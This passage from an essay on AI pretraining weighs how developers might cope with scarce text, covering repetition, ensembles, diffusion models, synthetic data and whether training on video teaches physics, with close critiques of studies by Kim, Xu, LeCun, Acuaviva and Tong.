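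Going from 3.75 to 3.17 is worth a great deal of text, because loss falls so slowly as text is added. According to their fits, the part of the loss above a floor of about 1.92 shrinks with the amount of data raised to the power 0.235. So:

data multiplier ≈ [(3.75 − 1.92) ÷ (3.17 − 1.92)]^(1/0.235) ≈ 5.1

Kim and colleagues report a gain equivalent to having 5.17 times as much text, but that figure assumes unlimited models, which no one can train. The best combination they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times as much text, and a single model of that size was worth 2.09 times as much. The method has achieved only these last two gains, which are still large.

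The best combination also scored 9% higher on average than the best baseline model on three science and common-sense tests. Kim and colleagues chose their methods before looking at these tests.

They then tried a more practical case, further training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but that overstates how much can be gained from scarce text. With the 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch alone, which updates the model more often, raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%. The 73-billion-token run didn't use the smaller batch and produced only one model, so a fairer baseline would probably have scored higher.

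Lovelace and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in weight decay cut the repetition penalty by about 70% but made models worse when they trained on each text only once. With 250 million distinct tokens, the stronger weight decay became the better choice only at about 3×10^18 FLOP, roughly 170 times the 2×10^16 FLOP that the Chinchilla rule recommends for that much text.

### Diffusion against next-token training

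Some researchers have proposed replacing next-token prediction with diffusion when text is scarce. A diffusion language model learns by filling in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides. Each pass over a page hides different tokens, so even the tenth gives the model new predictions to learn from.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for diffusion language models in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. They concede that diffusion needs two to five times as much text as next-token prediction when each text is used once. With repetition, however, they estimate from a formula fitted to smaller runs that a diffusion model of 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before it got worse. That training would take about 6.6×10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, to produce a fairly small model.

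The advantage shrank once the competition improved. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared both kinds of model at 257 million parameters, with 100 million distinct tokens:

| Weight decay | Diffusion loss | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.60 | 3.88 |
| Strong | 3.48 | 3.42 |

With the standard weight decay setting, Xu and colleagues reproduced the reported advantage of diffusion. With strong weight decay, both models improved and next-token prediction came out slightly ahead. That lead may not be real, because researchers can compute only an upper limit on the diffusion model's loss, and the true value could be below 3.48. Xu and colleagues had also chosen the strength of weight decay to suit next-token models. The result is best read as a tie, which they also found at 140 and 664 million parameters. This suggests that earlier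 studies had mostly measured how badly next-token models overfit under the usual settings.

Xu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but added a second exercise, in which the model predicts the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden. Together with strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the change has the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much distinct text, but it requires processing every batch twice.

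The method's most striking test result, a gain of 10.2 points on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, is weaker than it looks because the model scored 45% without the method, which is worse than guessing. Most of the other changes were small.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

Most of these experiments used between 50 million and a few billion distinct tokens. Epoch AI estimates that there are about 100 trillion tokens of good, distinct text, at least ten thousand times more, so applying the results to the largest models relies heavily on the fitted curves holding at much larger scales.

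Those curves give very different predictions outside the range of the experiments. Kim and colleagues estimated that the lowest loss achievable with unlimited text is about 1.9. Xu and colleagues, who drew on the same web dataset and also used strong weight decay, fitted a curve that levels off at a loss of 0.31. Each curve fits its own team's small runs well, but they can't both be right about trillions of tokens. The two teams agree that the simple Chinchilla formula fails when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues also found that the harm from having less text grows with model size, which is the objection Videau and colleagues raised about ordinary training.

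The results on a few epochs are the safest to extend to larger models, because they depend on ratios that a large developer could match. With 100 trillion good tokens and 5×10^28 FLOP, the compute at which Epoch AI expects datasets to catch up with the effective stock, a developer could train a model of about 20 trillion parameters for four epochs. The model would have five distinct tokens per parameter, and all the studies of repetition found that four epochs did little harm at that ratio. Epoch AI's assumption that repetition stretches the stock three or four times is therefore reasonable, at least judging by experiments on small models.

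The larger gains would require more compute than the budget above. The best combination in Kim and colleagues' study used models with seven parameters for every distinct token. At that ratio, 100 trillion tokens would require five models of 700 trillion parameters each. In Lovelace and colleagues' runs on 500 million tokens, strong weight decay began to help at 130 times the Chinchilla compute. Even if the same multiple held for 100 trillion tokens, strong weight decay would begin to help only at about 4×10^29 FLOP, eight times that budget.

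If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite, developers would close that gap in 18 months. If a shortage of chips or electricity slows them down first, they will have less use for these methods, but they will also use up the text more slowly. Either way, it seems developers can keep improving a model after fresh text runs out, but they will need to use more compute on the same pages.

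### Synthetic text

Developers can also vary the text before they reuse it. Chai and Xiong tried perhaps the easiest way, splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass. For a model of 45 million parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte when the text was used 16 times and the model would otherwise have memorised it. When the text was used only once, there was no memorisation to prevent, and the varied splitting raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte.

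A language model can vary the text much more by rewriting it. Sedova and colleagues point to two early attempts. Gunasekar and colleagues (2023) trained on generated textbook-style text, and Maini and colleagues (2024) had a model rephrase web pages. Xu and colleagues report that another study, from 2026, found that loss on ordinary web text kept falling as the number of rephrasings per document grew.

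The model that does the rewriting has usually trained on far more text than the model that learns from it, so some of these gains may come from that additional text rather than from better use of the same page. A developer whose best model has already trained on all the good text has no model trained on more good text to do the rewriting.

Training on synthetic text may also make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and several other teams reported model collapse, in which a model trained on another model's output performs worse than the original. That output is a limited sample of what the original model learned and may omit rare words and facts. A new model trained only on that sample can't recover them, and the losses add up if the process repeats.

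Kim and colleagues got more from the same text without adding outside knowledge. They trained a model of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, had it generate text without any prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. Their best single model of that size trained only on the real text had a loss of 3.57. The model trained on the mixture reached about 3.43, the limit they had projected for a single model of unlimited size. This improvement was equivalent to having 2.29 times as much text as the baseline.

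A new model can outperform the teacher that generated some of its training text. This may be because the new model starts from different random parameters and so picks up different patterns from the real text, while the generated text passes on the patterns the teacher found. The result resembles two models combined into one, an explanation Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work. When eight combined models generated the text instead, a single new model reached 3.36, close to the 3.32 of all eight together. A developer could therefore use the extra models during training and run only one afterwards.

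Kim and colleagues kept every real token in the mixture and went through only one round of generation, so their result doesn't refute model collapse, which is most likely when synthetic text replaces the real text round after round. Developers can avoid that by keeping their old datasets. The generated text helped the new model learn more of what was in the original 200 million tokens, but it contained no new facts, which limits the gain.

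Problems with checkable answers are different because the check adds information. A model can write a thousand attempts at a program, and tests can filter out the ones that fail. The remaining programs are better than the model's usual output, so training on them can teach it to do things it couldn't do reliably before. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check to score the attempts directly. Compute and the supply of good problems are the main limits on how much of this text can be produced. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the checking. Checking a written claim about how a wet cardboard box will buckle requires a good simulator or a physical test.

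## What text alone can teach about the physical world

Repeating or rewriting text can't add facts about the world that nobody wrote down. Yann LeCun, probably the best-known advocate of learning from video, thinks this limit would hold language models back even if text never ran out. LeCun won the Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. He now chairs AMI Labs, which builds world models, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

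### Counting the bytes a child sees

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, compared a language model's training text with what reaches a child's brain through the eyes by the age of four:

text: 3×10^13 tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9×10^14 bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15×10^14 bytes

A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to finish the text, yet the four-year-old has taken in slightly more data. LeCun concludes that human-level AI requires data from the real world.

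The child's lead over the language model is too small to support a strong conclusion. If a token is four bytes, as in Epoch AI's estimate of the web, the model's text comes to 1.2×10^14 bytes, more than the child has seen. The 100 trillion tokens of good, distinct text that Epoch AI estimates exist would come to about 3×10^14 bytes at LeCun's three bytes per token, roughly what a child sees in ten years.

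The gap between the text and a child's visual input used to look much larger. In 2024 LeCun put the text at 2×10^13 bytes and the visual input at 10^15, fifty times as much (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He assumed that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, checked that rate and found an estimate nearer 2 megabytes. By September 2025 LeCun's slides also used the lower rate, along with a larger figure for the text (LeCun, 2025). The correction was right, but it removed nearly all of the difference that had made the comparison striking.

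LeCun's argument is stronger if we count words instead of bytes. The psychologist Frank (2023) estimates that a child in an environment with little language may hear only 6 million words by the age of five, and that a literate 20-year-old has encountered perhaps 400 million. LeCun's language model is trained on 20 trillion, 50,000 times as many as the 20-year-old has encountered. Frank points out that even the child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game, while models trained on a human-sized amount of text produce incoherent sentences. Children must be getting a lot from something other than words, which might be vision but might also be touch, other people, or a brain prepared by evolution.

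### Why bytes are a poor measure

Much of what people see is repetition. A commenter on the forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* gives the example of looking at the same bedroom wall again, which teaches almost nothing. Video files show how much repetition there can be. Uncompressed high-definition film takes up about 150 megabytes a second, but a streaming service can send a version that looks nearly the same using less than one megabyte a second.

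The retina discards most of what it receives before the signal reaches the optic nerve, so LeCun's figure is less inflated than a count of raw pixels would be. Text can also be compressed about elevenfold, since a language model with a loss of 1.96 needs about 2.8 bits per token, against 32 bits for four bytes. These corrections are too rough to show which source has more information, but they are much larger than the difference between 0.9 and 1.15.

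LeCun's argument for JEPA also makes the byte count less persuasive. If a good model should ignore unpredictable details, which make up most of the visual stream, then the size of that stream is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he also said that learning from video by prediction turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

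Text has another advantage, as Fridman suggested to LeCun in the 2024 interview, because people have already compressed what they have seen of the world into language. "Glass is brittle" summarizes what people learned from seeing many glasses break. A model trained on a mechanics textbook can calculate that a cup pushed off a 75-centimetre table lands after √(2 × 0.75 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 0.39 seconds, even if its training included no footage of falling objects.

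LeCun replied that language is only a rough representation of what people perceive and imagine. His example was picturing how a water bottle would look after a quarter turn, which doesn't seem to involve words. He is right that language leaves a lot out. People write down laws, instructions and surprises, but hardly anyone writes that the cup stayed on the table, because every reader knows it would. Even when a text contains the right equation, using it often requires measurements that nobody recorded. Books cover the physics of cloth, for example, but not the stiffness of a particular shirt or the way it landed on the chair.

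People blind from birth get none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes of optic nerve data, but they learn that dropped things fall, that a cup in a closed cupboard is still there, and how the rooms of a house fit together. So ordinary physical knowledge doesn't require vision, which is a problem for any argument based on the optic nerve. It may still require a body, since a blind child can pick up the cup, feel its weight and hear it land. This fits what LeCun told Fridman, that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, possibly a simulated one. It also shows a limit of video, which shows the cup but gives no direct access to its weight.

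### What language models learn about the visible world

A language model trained only on text has no senses, so it is a good test of how much text can teach. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained such models at Meta, ranging from 340 million to 13 billion parameters. They then attached a vision encoder, which turns an image into features, and trained each model to use it on a million captioned images and 3.5 million further examples, 2 million of which included images. In their main experiments, they varied the text and kept this visual training the same, so differences in scores on 16 sets of questions about images reflect what the models had learned from text.

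Training on more text generally made the models better at answering questions about images, and the kind of text also mattered. Han and colleagues trained 16 models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. On tests of counting, depth and spatial relations, the best models were trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing about art or food.

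When Han and colleagues mixed the sources, a small amount of visual description was enough, while reasoning text kept helping until it made up about 75% of the mixture. Their explanation for why code helps a model understand photographs is that code and mathematics teach a general reasoning skill, which the model can apply to whatever the vision encoder supplies. The benefit on tests that required reasoning appeared with all three vision encoders they tried, which supports this explanation.

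Their exact recipe is less certain. The best blend in their search, with 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, averaged 32.7%, while the worst averaged 30.7%. They used a fixed random seed throughout, so some of that two-point difference could be luck.

Text helped much less with perception. Reading charts and recognising objects depended more on the vision encoder and on later training with images. When Han and colleagues removed the examples that taught perception, scores on reading text and charts fell sharply. Apparently, a model can learn to reason about a scene from text but needs images to learn to recognise what is in it.

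Another experiment they review needs no vision encoder. Language models can write programs that draw two- and three-dimensional scenes. Sharma and colleagues (2024) used the resulting pictures to train vision models that worked on real photographs. This is stronger evidence that text contains visual knowledge, because the language models had to supply the shapes and layouts themselves.

All of this concerns still images. A model can identify that a ball is left of a box without being able to predict what will happen when the ball rolls into it. Garrido and colleagues found that vision-language models, which learn mainly from text, did little better than chance at spotting videos of physically impossible events.

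### Do text and vision models converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024) propose a general explanation for why text teaches models about images. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that text and images are both projections of the same world, so models trained on either will converge on the same description of it as they get larger.

Han and colleagues measure this convergence using Huh and colleagues' method, with captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they find its 20 nearest neighbours, the other images that a vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions with a language model, then calculate what share of the neighbours appear in both lists. The overlap is high if, for example, a photograph of a heron has photographs of egrets and storks as its neighbours, and the heron's caption has the captions of those same photographs as its neighbours. With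 1,000 image-caption pairs, unrelated lists would share only about 2% of their neighbours, so even a modest overlap can be more than chance.

The measure shows whether two models represent the same things as similar. Agreement is evidence of shared structure, but a model could group herons with egrets without encoding anything about how either bird takes off. To test whether models converge on physics, researchers would need to compare how the models represent events, such as a fall and a bounce, rather than objects and places.

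Both sides use Plato's cave as a metaphor. According to The Decoder, Tong and colleagues call text a "lossy compression of reality" and compare language models to prisoners who describe shadows without seeing the objects. Han and colleagues treat images as shadows too, and think a strong enough model could work out the world from either text or images. (Tong and Fan worked on both papers.) The metaphor can't settle the disagreement, but Tong and colleagues themselves found that adding text improved visual prediction, which suggests that text and images contain much of the same information.

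### Physics in words

Language models do best on physics when the problem and the answer are both in writing, because solving a textbook problem mostly means choosing the right law and doing the algebra. LeCun now concedes much of their ability at this kind of work. In 2024 he told Fridman that language models "can't really reason". In his 2026 slides, he instead asks why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table.

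The complaint that AI can't clear a dinner table is fair, but it is weak evidence about what text can teach, because the task also requires seeing the plates, controlling a hand and recovering when something slips. A person who knew everything about how plates stack could still fail at it if blindfolded and wearing oven gloves.

Everyday physical reasoning is harder to test in writing. The best-known test, PIQA, asks which of two ways of doing a practical task would work. Han and colleagues included it among their language tests but reported only the average across all of them, about 53% for their 3-billion-parameter models, so their result doesn't isolate physical knowledge. Even a high score on PIQA would be hard to interpret, because a model might have worked out that one method would fail or might have read a household tip recommending the other.

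The strongest current models are also poor evidence of what text alone can teach, because developers train many of them on images as well. Isolating what text contributes requires controlled experiments like Han and colleagues', which use much smaller models.

### A video model against a language model

Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*. They trained a 5-billion-parameter video diffusion model, CogVideoX1.5, and a 4-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3, on the same puzzles. They froze each model's original weights and trained only small adapters, which are extra weights that adjust its behaviour. If a model learns a new puzzle from a few examples this way, its pretraining probably gave it something useful.

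Every puzzle was a grid. The language model received the grid as a list of numbers and had to write out the solved grid. The video model received a picture of the grid and had to generate a short clip that showed the puzzle in the first half and the solution in the second. Acuaviva and colleagues took the clip's last frame as the video model's answer. In most tests, an answer counted only if the whole grid was correct.

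On ARC-AGI, where a model must infer a rule from two to five examples and apply it to a new grid, the video model solved 16.75% of the tasks and the language model 8%, with two attempts each. (Commercial language models have since done far better on this version of the test, so the scores show nothing about the limits of language models.)

For the other puzzles, Acuaviva and colleagues varied the number of training examples. These are some of the results, as percentages of test puzzles solved:

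| Task | Video model, 100 examples | Language model, 100 examples | Video model, 1,000 examples | Language model, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 60 | 1 | 79 | 14 |
| Hitori, a 5×5 number puzzle | 92 | 28 | 96 | 86 |
| Connect 4, winning move | 85 | 69 | 90 | 76 |
| Chess, mate in one | 8 | 24 | 22 | 56 |
| Large mazes, after training on small ones | 59 | 0 | 86.5 | 33.5 |
| Shortest path | 70 | 5 | 94.5 | 50 |
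| Langton's ant, ten steps ahead | 8 | 1 | 98 | 47 |

The video model's widest lead came when the training and test mazes were the same size. After 100 examples, the video model solved 94% of them and the language model 0.5%. The language model needed 5,000 examples to reach 92.5%. It also caught up on several tasks with that many examples, so the video model's advantage was mainly that it learned faster. On full-size Sudoku, though, the language model still scored only 55% after 5,000 examples, compared with the video model's 86%.

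Langton's ant is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change colour according to a fixed rule. On two-dimensional automata such as the Game of Life, the video model again learned from less data, scoring 96% after 30 examples while the language model scored 63%. On one-dimensional automata, which are single rows of cells, neither model was consistently better. With 50 examples of one rule, the language model scored 97% and the video model 1%. With 100 examples of another, the video model scored 99% and the language model 27%.

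The language model also won at chess, probably because, as Acuaviva and colleagues suggest, people have written so much about it. On ConceptARC, a set of puzzles grouped by concept, the video model averaged 33% and the language model 24%, though the language model did better on puzzles about order, by 27% to 7%. A larger video model, Wan2.1, averaged 41%. But pretraining on video doesn't guarantee an advantage, since another video model, LTX, averaged 24%, the same as the language model, despite having 13 billion parameters. Acuaviva and colleagues attribute this to how heavily LTX compresses its input.

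### Was it a fair test?

Turning a grid into text puts the language model at a disadvantage. In a 21×21 maze, cells that are side by side stay next to each other in the list, but a cell and the one below it are 21 numbers apart. The model has to infer that they touch before it can find a path. In a one-dimensional automaton, the neighbours that matter are already next to each other in the text, and the two models performed about equally well.

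That pattern suggests the format explains some of the gap. But it would also appear if pretraining on video had taught the video model about two-dimensional space, as Acuaviva and colleagues believe. Giving the language model each cell's row and column would help separate the two explanations.

To check whether images would work better than text, they trained Gemma, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 Sudokus as text, as images and as both. It solved 6% with text, 6% with both and none with images alone. Text worked better than images alone for that model, but a test of one small model on one puzzle can't establish that it always does.

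The way the models produce answers may matter just as much. The language model wrote its grid one piece at a time, with no space for intermediate steps and no way to revise. A diffusion model refines the whole picture over many steps, so it can correct one part of a Sudoku to fit another. That would help even if the model had never been trained on video. Acuaviva and colleagues report no control that isolates the effect of video, such as the same network without pretraining or one pretrained only on still images. Their results show that this video model learned most of the puzzles faster than this language model did, but not how much of that advantage came from training on video.

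LeCun can't easily cite the result as support for his own approach either, because the winner was a generative video model and he advises researchers in his slides to abandon generative models.

The experiment also has little to do with physics. The puzzles involve no forces, weights or materials, and the training clips show one still picture followed by another, with no motion. The video model seems to have brought to them a sense of visual structure, such as which cells touch, which shapes are closed and where a path leads. Connect 4 comes closest to physics, because each token drops to the lowest free space in its column. After ten examples, the video model found the winning move 74% of the time and the language model 8%. But even there, a model can learn from the pictures where tokens end up without knowing anything about gravity.

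## Experiments that train on text and video together

Acuaviva and colleagues compared two finished models that differed in much more than their training data. Training one model from scratch on text alone and another on the same text plus video shows more clearly what video adds. Tong and colleagues at Meta and New York University did this in *Beyond Language Modeling*, the study people cite most often for the claims that text is running out and that video teaches physics. The paper has no evidence of its own that text is running out. It does have evidence that video teaches physics, but that evidence covers less than most accounts suggest.

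### One model, two losses

The model is a single network that takes in text tokens and picture tokens in one sequence. It learns text by ordinary next-token prediction. For video frames it uses flow matching, a form of diffusion. An image encoder called SigLIP 2 first turns each frame into 256 tokens, each a list of features. The training program then picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the clean features with noise:

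noisy features = (1 − t) × noise + t × clean features

The model uses the noisy features and everything earlier in the sequence to predict the clean features minus the noise, which is the direction that removes the noise. The frame loss is the squared error of that prediction, and the total loss is the text loss plus three times the frame loss. To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and takes 25 small steps in the directions it predicts, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

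(LeCun, who tells researchers to abandon generative models, was one of the study's four advisers. A model that generates features instead of pixels is at least closer to his own approach.)

The standard model has 2.3 billion parameters. Text and picture tokens share the attention layers, where tokens exchange information, but each kind has its own feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each token therefore uses only 1.5 billion of the parameters. All parameters start from random values except those of SigLIP 2, which had already been trained on captioned images and stays frozen.

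Tong and colleagues sampled their video at one frame per second. At 256 tokens a frame, 520 billion tokens of video come to about two billion frames, or 560,000 hours if none of the footage repeats. But the low frame rate is a serious handicap for learning mechanics. A cup pushed off a table lands in about 0.39 seconds, so at most one frame catches it in the air, and no sequence of frames shows it speeding up. A model can learn from such footage that a pushed cup ends up on the floor, or how a street changes as a camera moves along it, but the footage shows very little of how things fall, bounce or collide.

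### What video does to the text

The baseline model trained on 520 billion tokens of web text. Three other models each trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of either video without words, captioned images from the web collection MetaCLIP, or a mixture of video, captioned images and video paired with actions. Tong and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on held-out web text and on Notes, an in-house collection less like the training text.

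On web text, the model with plain video did slightly better than the text-only baseline. The full mixture did slightly worse, and captioned images did worst. The three ranked in the same order on Notes, but all did worse than the baseline. Adding visual data of any kind seems to make a model slightly worse on unfamiliar writing.

The models with extra data also processed twice as many tokens as the baseline. That comparison is reasonable for a developer who has run out of new text and needs another source of tokens, but such a developer could also train on the same text again. According to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text and the corrected Chinchilla constants, a second pass over 520 billion tokens would lower this model's loss by about 0.02, reducing its perplexity by about 2%. Tong and colleagues didn't train a model that way, so their results don't show whether training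 on video is a better use of compute than repeating text.

The separate feed-forward layers probably explain much of why video did so little harm. In one of Tong and colleagues' comparisons, switching from shared to separate layers cut text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. The architecture can also affect whether pictures help or hurt. In their largest scaling runs, an ordinary model reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web text when trained on both text and pictures, and 13.6 when trained on text alone. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, reached 12.3 with pictures and 12.0 without, so the pictures did slight harm.

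### Are captions to blame?

Tong and colleagues think training on captioned images makes a model worse at predicting ordinary prose because of the captions rather than the images. A caption such as "Brown dog on beach, stock photo" is not much like the prose on a typical web page.

To test this, they compared three sources of captions. They converted samples of captions and web text into lists of numbers that represent meaning, averaged each set, and measured how far each caption average was from the web-text average. The original MetaCLIP captions were closest, at 0.196, followed by captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock at 0.215 and captions that a model had rewritten for MetaCLIP's images at 0.286. The two more distant sets worsened perplexity more, especially on Notes. The comparison covers only three sources, which also differ in other ways, but the explanation is sensible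 and fits the result for video without words.

Captions aren't the whole explanation, however. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up from Meta and the University of Oxford, describes smaller runs in which models trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion of pictures, mostly without captions. Compared with text alone, instructional video raised perplexity by 0.052 and natural photographs by 0.075. Both changes are well under 1%, but they go in the opposite direction from Tong and colleagues' result for video, and captions can explain little of them. The two studies used different footage and very different amounts of it. Together, the results suggest that plain video has almost no effect on how well a model of this design predicts web text, and it is unclear whether the small effect it does have is good or bad.

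The follow-up also gives reason to doubt that a slightly lower text perplexity after training on video means the model has learned physics. Its researchers replaced the photographs with simpler and simpler pictures. Images of random noise lowered text perplexity by 0.183, and images of a single flat colour lowered it by 0.211. A model can't learn anything about the world from a plain green square, yet such squares lowered perplexity by more than real video changed it in either direction. The researchers suggest that an easy task in one medium helps the layers that both media share.

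The effect depends on the separate layers here too. When text and flat-coloured pictures shared every layer, perplexity rose by 0.272 instead of falling.

The follow-up reproduced Tong and colleagues' finding that adding text to the training data improves a model's predictions of images, even when the model generates the images without a written prompt. Gibberish in which every word was one letter repeated several times lowered the image loss the most, more than real web text did, so at least part of the benefit does not depend on what the text describes.

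### Adding pictures and replacing text

For video to replace text, it would have to improve a model's language roughly as extra text would. Leaving perplexity unchanged isn't enough.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests more directly whether visual data can replace text, although it uses still images. Each model trained on a trillion tokens, and only the share of text varied. The rest was image data, half for learning to describe images and half for learning to generate them.

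| Share of text | Text perplexity | Average on language tests | Average on picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.27 | 41.9% | 32.7% |
| 50% | 15.98 | 46.6% | 37.0% |
| 70% | 15.68 | 47.0% | 38.1% |
| 90% | 15.48 | 48.1% | 35.8% |

Reducing text from 90% of the training data to 50% worsens results surprisingly little, considering that it removes 400 billion tokens of text, but reducing it to 10% worsens them a great deal. Among these runs, even answers to questions about pictures were best when 70% of the training data was text. Each mixture was run only once, with a fixed random seed, so the small differences between neighbouring rows may be luck, but the first row is far from the others.

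Text was not scarce in this experiment, and the images took up compute that could have gone to text. A developer with no fresh text left wouldn't face that trade-off. The experiment still suggests that a model trained mostly on pictures would be a poor language model, and video has no obvious advantage over pictures for teaching grammar or law.

### Questions about pictures

Tong and colleagues found clearer benefits when they asked their models questions about images. They trained each model on example questions, then tested it on 16 sets of questions covering tasks such as reading charts, counting objects and judging depth.

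In one experiment, three models each trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of other data, which was plain video for one model, captioned images for another and text for the third. All three beat a model that trained only on questions about pictures, for 100 billion tokens.

Unlabeled video helped a model answer questions in words, but text helped as well, so the experiment is better evidence for varied training data than for video in particular. The model used for comparison may also have been weak. If the questions came from the set of seven million examples that Tong and colleagues used elsewhere, 100 billion tokens would be about 14,000 per example. An image takes 256 tokens and a question and answer usually take far fewer, so the model would have trained on the same questions dozens of times.

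In a larger test, Tong and colleagues compared a text-only model with one that had also trained on 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images and action data. After both had trained on the same picture questions, the second model did better with every type of image encoder. This was to be expected, because the text-only model had never received an image before this last stage. It had to learn to use the encoder's features from a short warm-up and one pass through the questions, while the other model had already trained with them. Because the mixture included captioned images, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from video. Tong and colleagues conclude that captioned images are essential for this kind of ability.

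These questions are mostly about still pictures in any case. A model can do well on them without knowing what happens next.

### Predicting the view from a moving robot

The navigation test comes closest to physical prediction. It uses recordings from small robots driving outdoors and indoors, which Bar and colleagues had assembled for an earlier system, the Navigation World Model. Each training example has four frames from the robot's camera, a movement, and the frame recorded afterwards. Tong and colleagues wrote the movement as ordinary text, using a string of numbers for how far the robot moved and turned. The model has to generate the final frame from the first four and the text.

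To score a model, they had it plan a route to a place shown in a goal picture:

1. The planning program draws 120 random sequences of eight movements, which cover two seconds of driving.
2. For each sequence, the model generates the eight views the robot would see along the way.
3. The program compares each final view with the goal picture and keeps the five sequences whose views look most like it.
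4. It averages those five into a single plan.

The test compares the planned route with the one the real robot took earlier, so no robot drives during the test. One score is the distance between the two routes, and a second measures errors in the individual movements.

The first experiment tested which kind of extra data helps most. Every model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data. One baseline had nothing more, and another had a further 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Each remaining model had an extra 50 billion tokens of plain video, video with text annotations, captioned images or text. Plain video gave the most accurate routes, but each of the other kinds, including text, also helped more than doubling the navigation data.

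This is the study's best evidence that models can learn something better from video than from text. With equal amounts of data and the same task, video gave better results. This makes sense, since a lot of ordinary video comes from cameras moving through streets and rooms.

The comparison with doubled navigation data is less impressive than it sounds. Fifty billion tokens amount to nearly 200 million frames, or more than 13,000 hours at the planner's four frames a second. Robot datasets in the mixture, such as RECON and SCAND, are far smaller. The model must have repeated them many times, so doubling the tokens meant still more repetition. The experiments on repeated text found that almost any new data can help more than a hundredth pass over old data.

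### The 1% result

In a second experiment, Tong and colleagues fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Accuracy improved little beyond about 1%. They conclude that the model acquires the core of this ability from general training and needs only a little navigation data to apply it.

Press coverage overstated this result. ThePrint's *Meta, NYU study finds video, not text, is better at teaching AI* (2026) reported that the model had absorbed the remaining 99% of its ability "simply from watching ordinary video". But the 1% is a share of the training data, and nobody measured how much of the model's ability came from each source. A small share of the data could supply a larger share of the ability.

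The other 99% also wasn't ordinary video. Tong and colleagues give the recipe in an appendix, and with 1% navigation data it works out like this:

| Data | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 25% | 50 billion |
| Plain video | 25% | 50 billion |
| Captioned images and video annotated with actions | 49% | 98 billion |
| Navigation | 1% | 2 billion |

Plain video made up only a quarter of the mixture, and the annotated video matters even more for interpreting the result. Tong and colleagues gave another model two consecutive pieces of a YouTube clip and had it describe the action that led from one to the other, which produced about 12 million descriptions. Their model then received the earlier frames and the description and had to generate the later frames. This is nearly the same as the navigation task, except that the action is given in words, such as "the man opens the gate", instead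 of a string of numbers. A model trained this way has therefore been trained extensively to predict the results of actions before it is given a robot task.

One percent is also not a trivial amount of navigation data. It comes to two billion tokens, or nearly eight million frames, which is enough for about 1.5 million examples. The smallest share tested was 0.1%, so the experiment can't show what the model would do with no navigation data.

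In some examples, the model follows instructions that no navigation dataset contains, such as "get out of the shadow!". The generated views are striking, but they are selected examples with no reported success rate. The annotated videos had also already taught the model to connect written actions with changes in a picture.

### Is navigation physics?

A robot's view changes mainly because the robot moves. Predicting the view requires a grasp of perspective, because nearby posts slide past quickly, distant buildings hardly move, and a left turn shifts everything to the right. This is useful knowledge of the physical world. But almost everything in the scene stays where it is, so a model could get a perfect score without knowing that a ball bounces, that water takes the shape of its container, or that a heavy box is harder to push than a light one.

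The test may also be too coarse to separate good models from very good ones. The planner tries only 120 routes at a time and looks two seconds ahead, so at some point better predictions will stop producing better plans. That could explain some of the levelling off at 1%.

The frozen encoder complicates the comparison between text and video. SigLIP 2 had already learned from captioned images, so every model in the experiment, including the one whose extra data was text, started with a good way to represent images. The results therefore show what video adds to that encoder. Tong and colleagues also tried a version that takes in raw pixels, and it came fairly close on questions about images, but they report no navigation results for it.

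No model learned navigation from text alone, and it's hard to see how one could, since the task is to produce a picture. The closest was the model trained on equal amounts of navigation data and text, which still trained on nearly 200 million frames. The experiment therefore supports the claim that video is a better supplement than text for this task. It can't show that text is unable to teach how space works, because every model had another way to learn it.

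### Can a model put into words what it learns from frames?

Any knowledge of the physical world that a model gains from video might stay in the part of the model that generates pictures. For a developer who wants a better language model, the important test is therefore whether training on video improves answers to written questions about physical situations.

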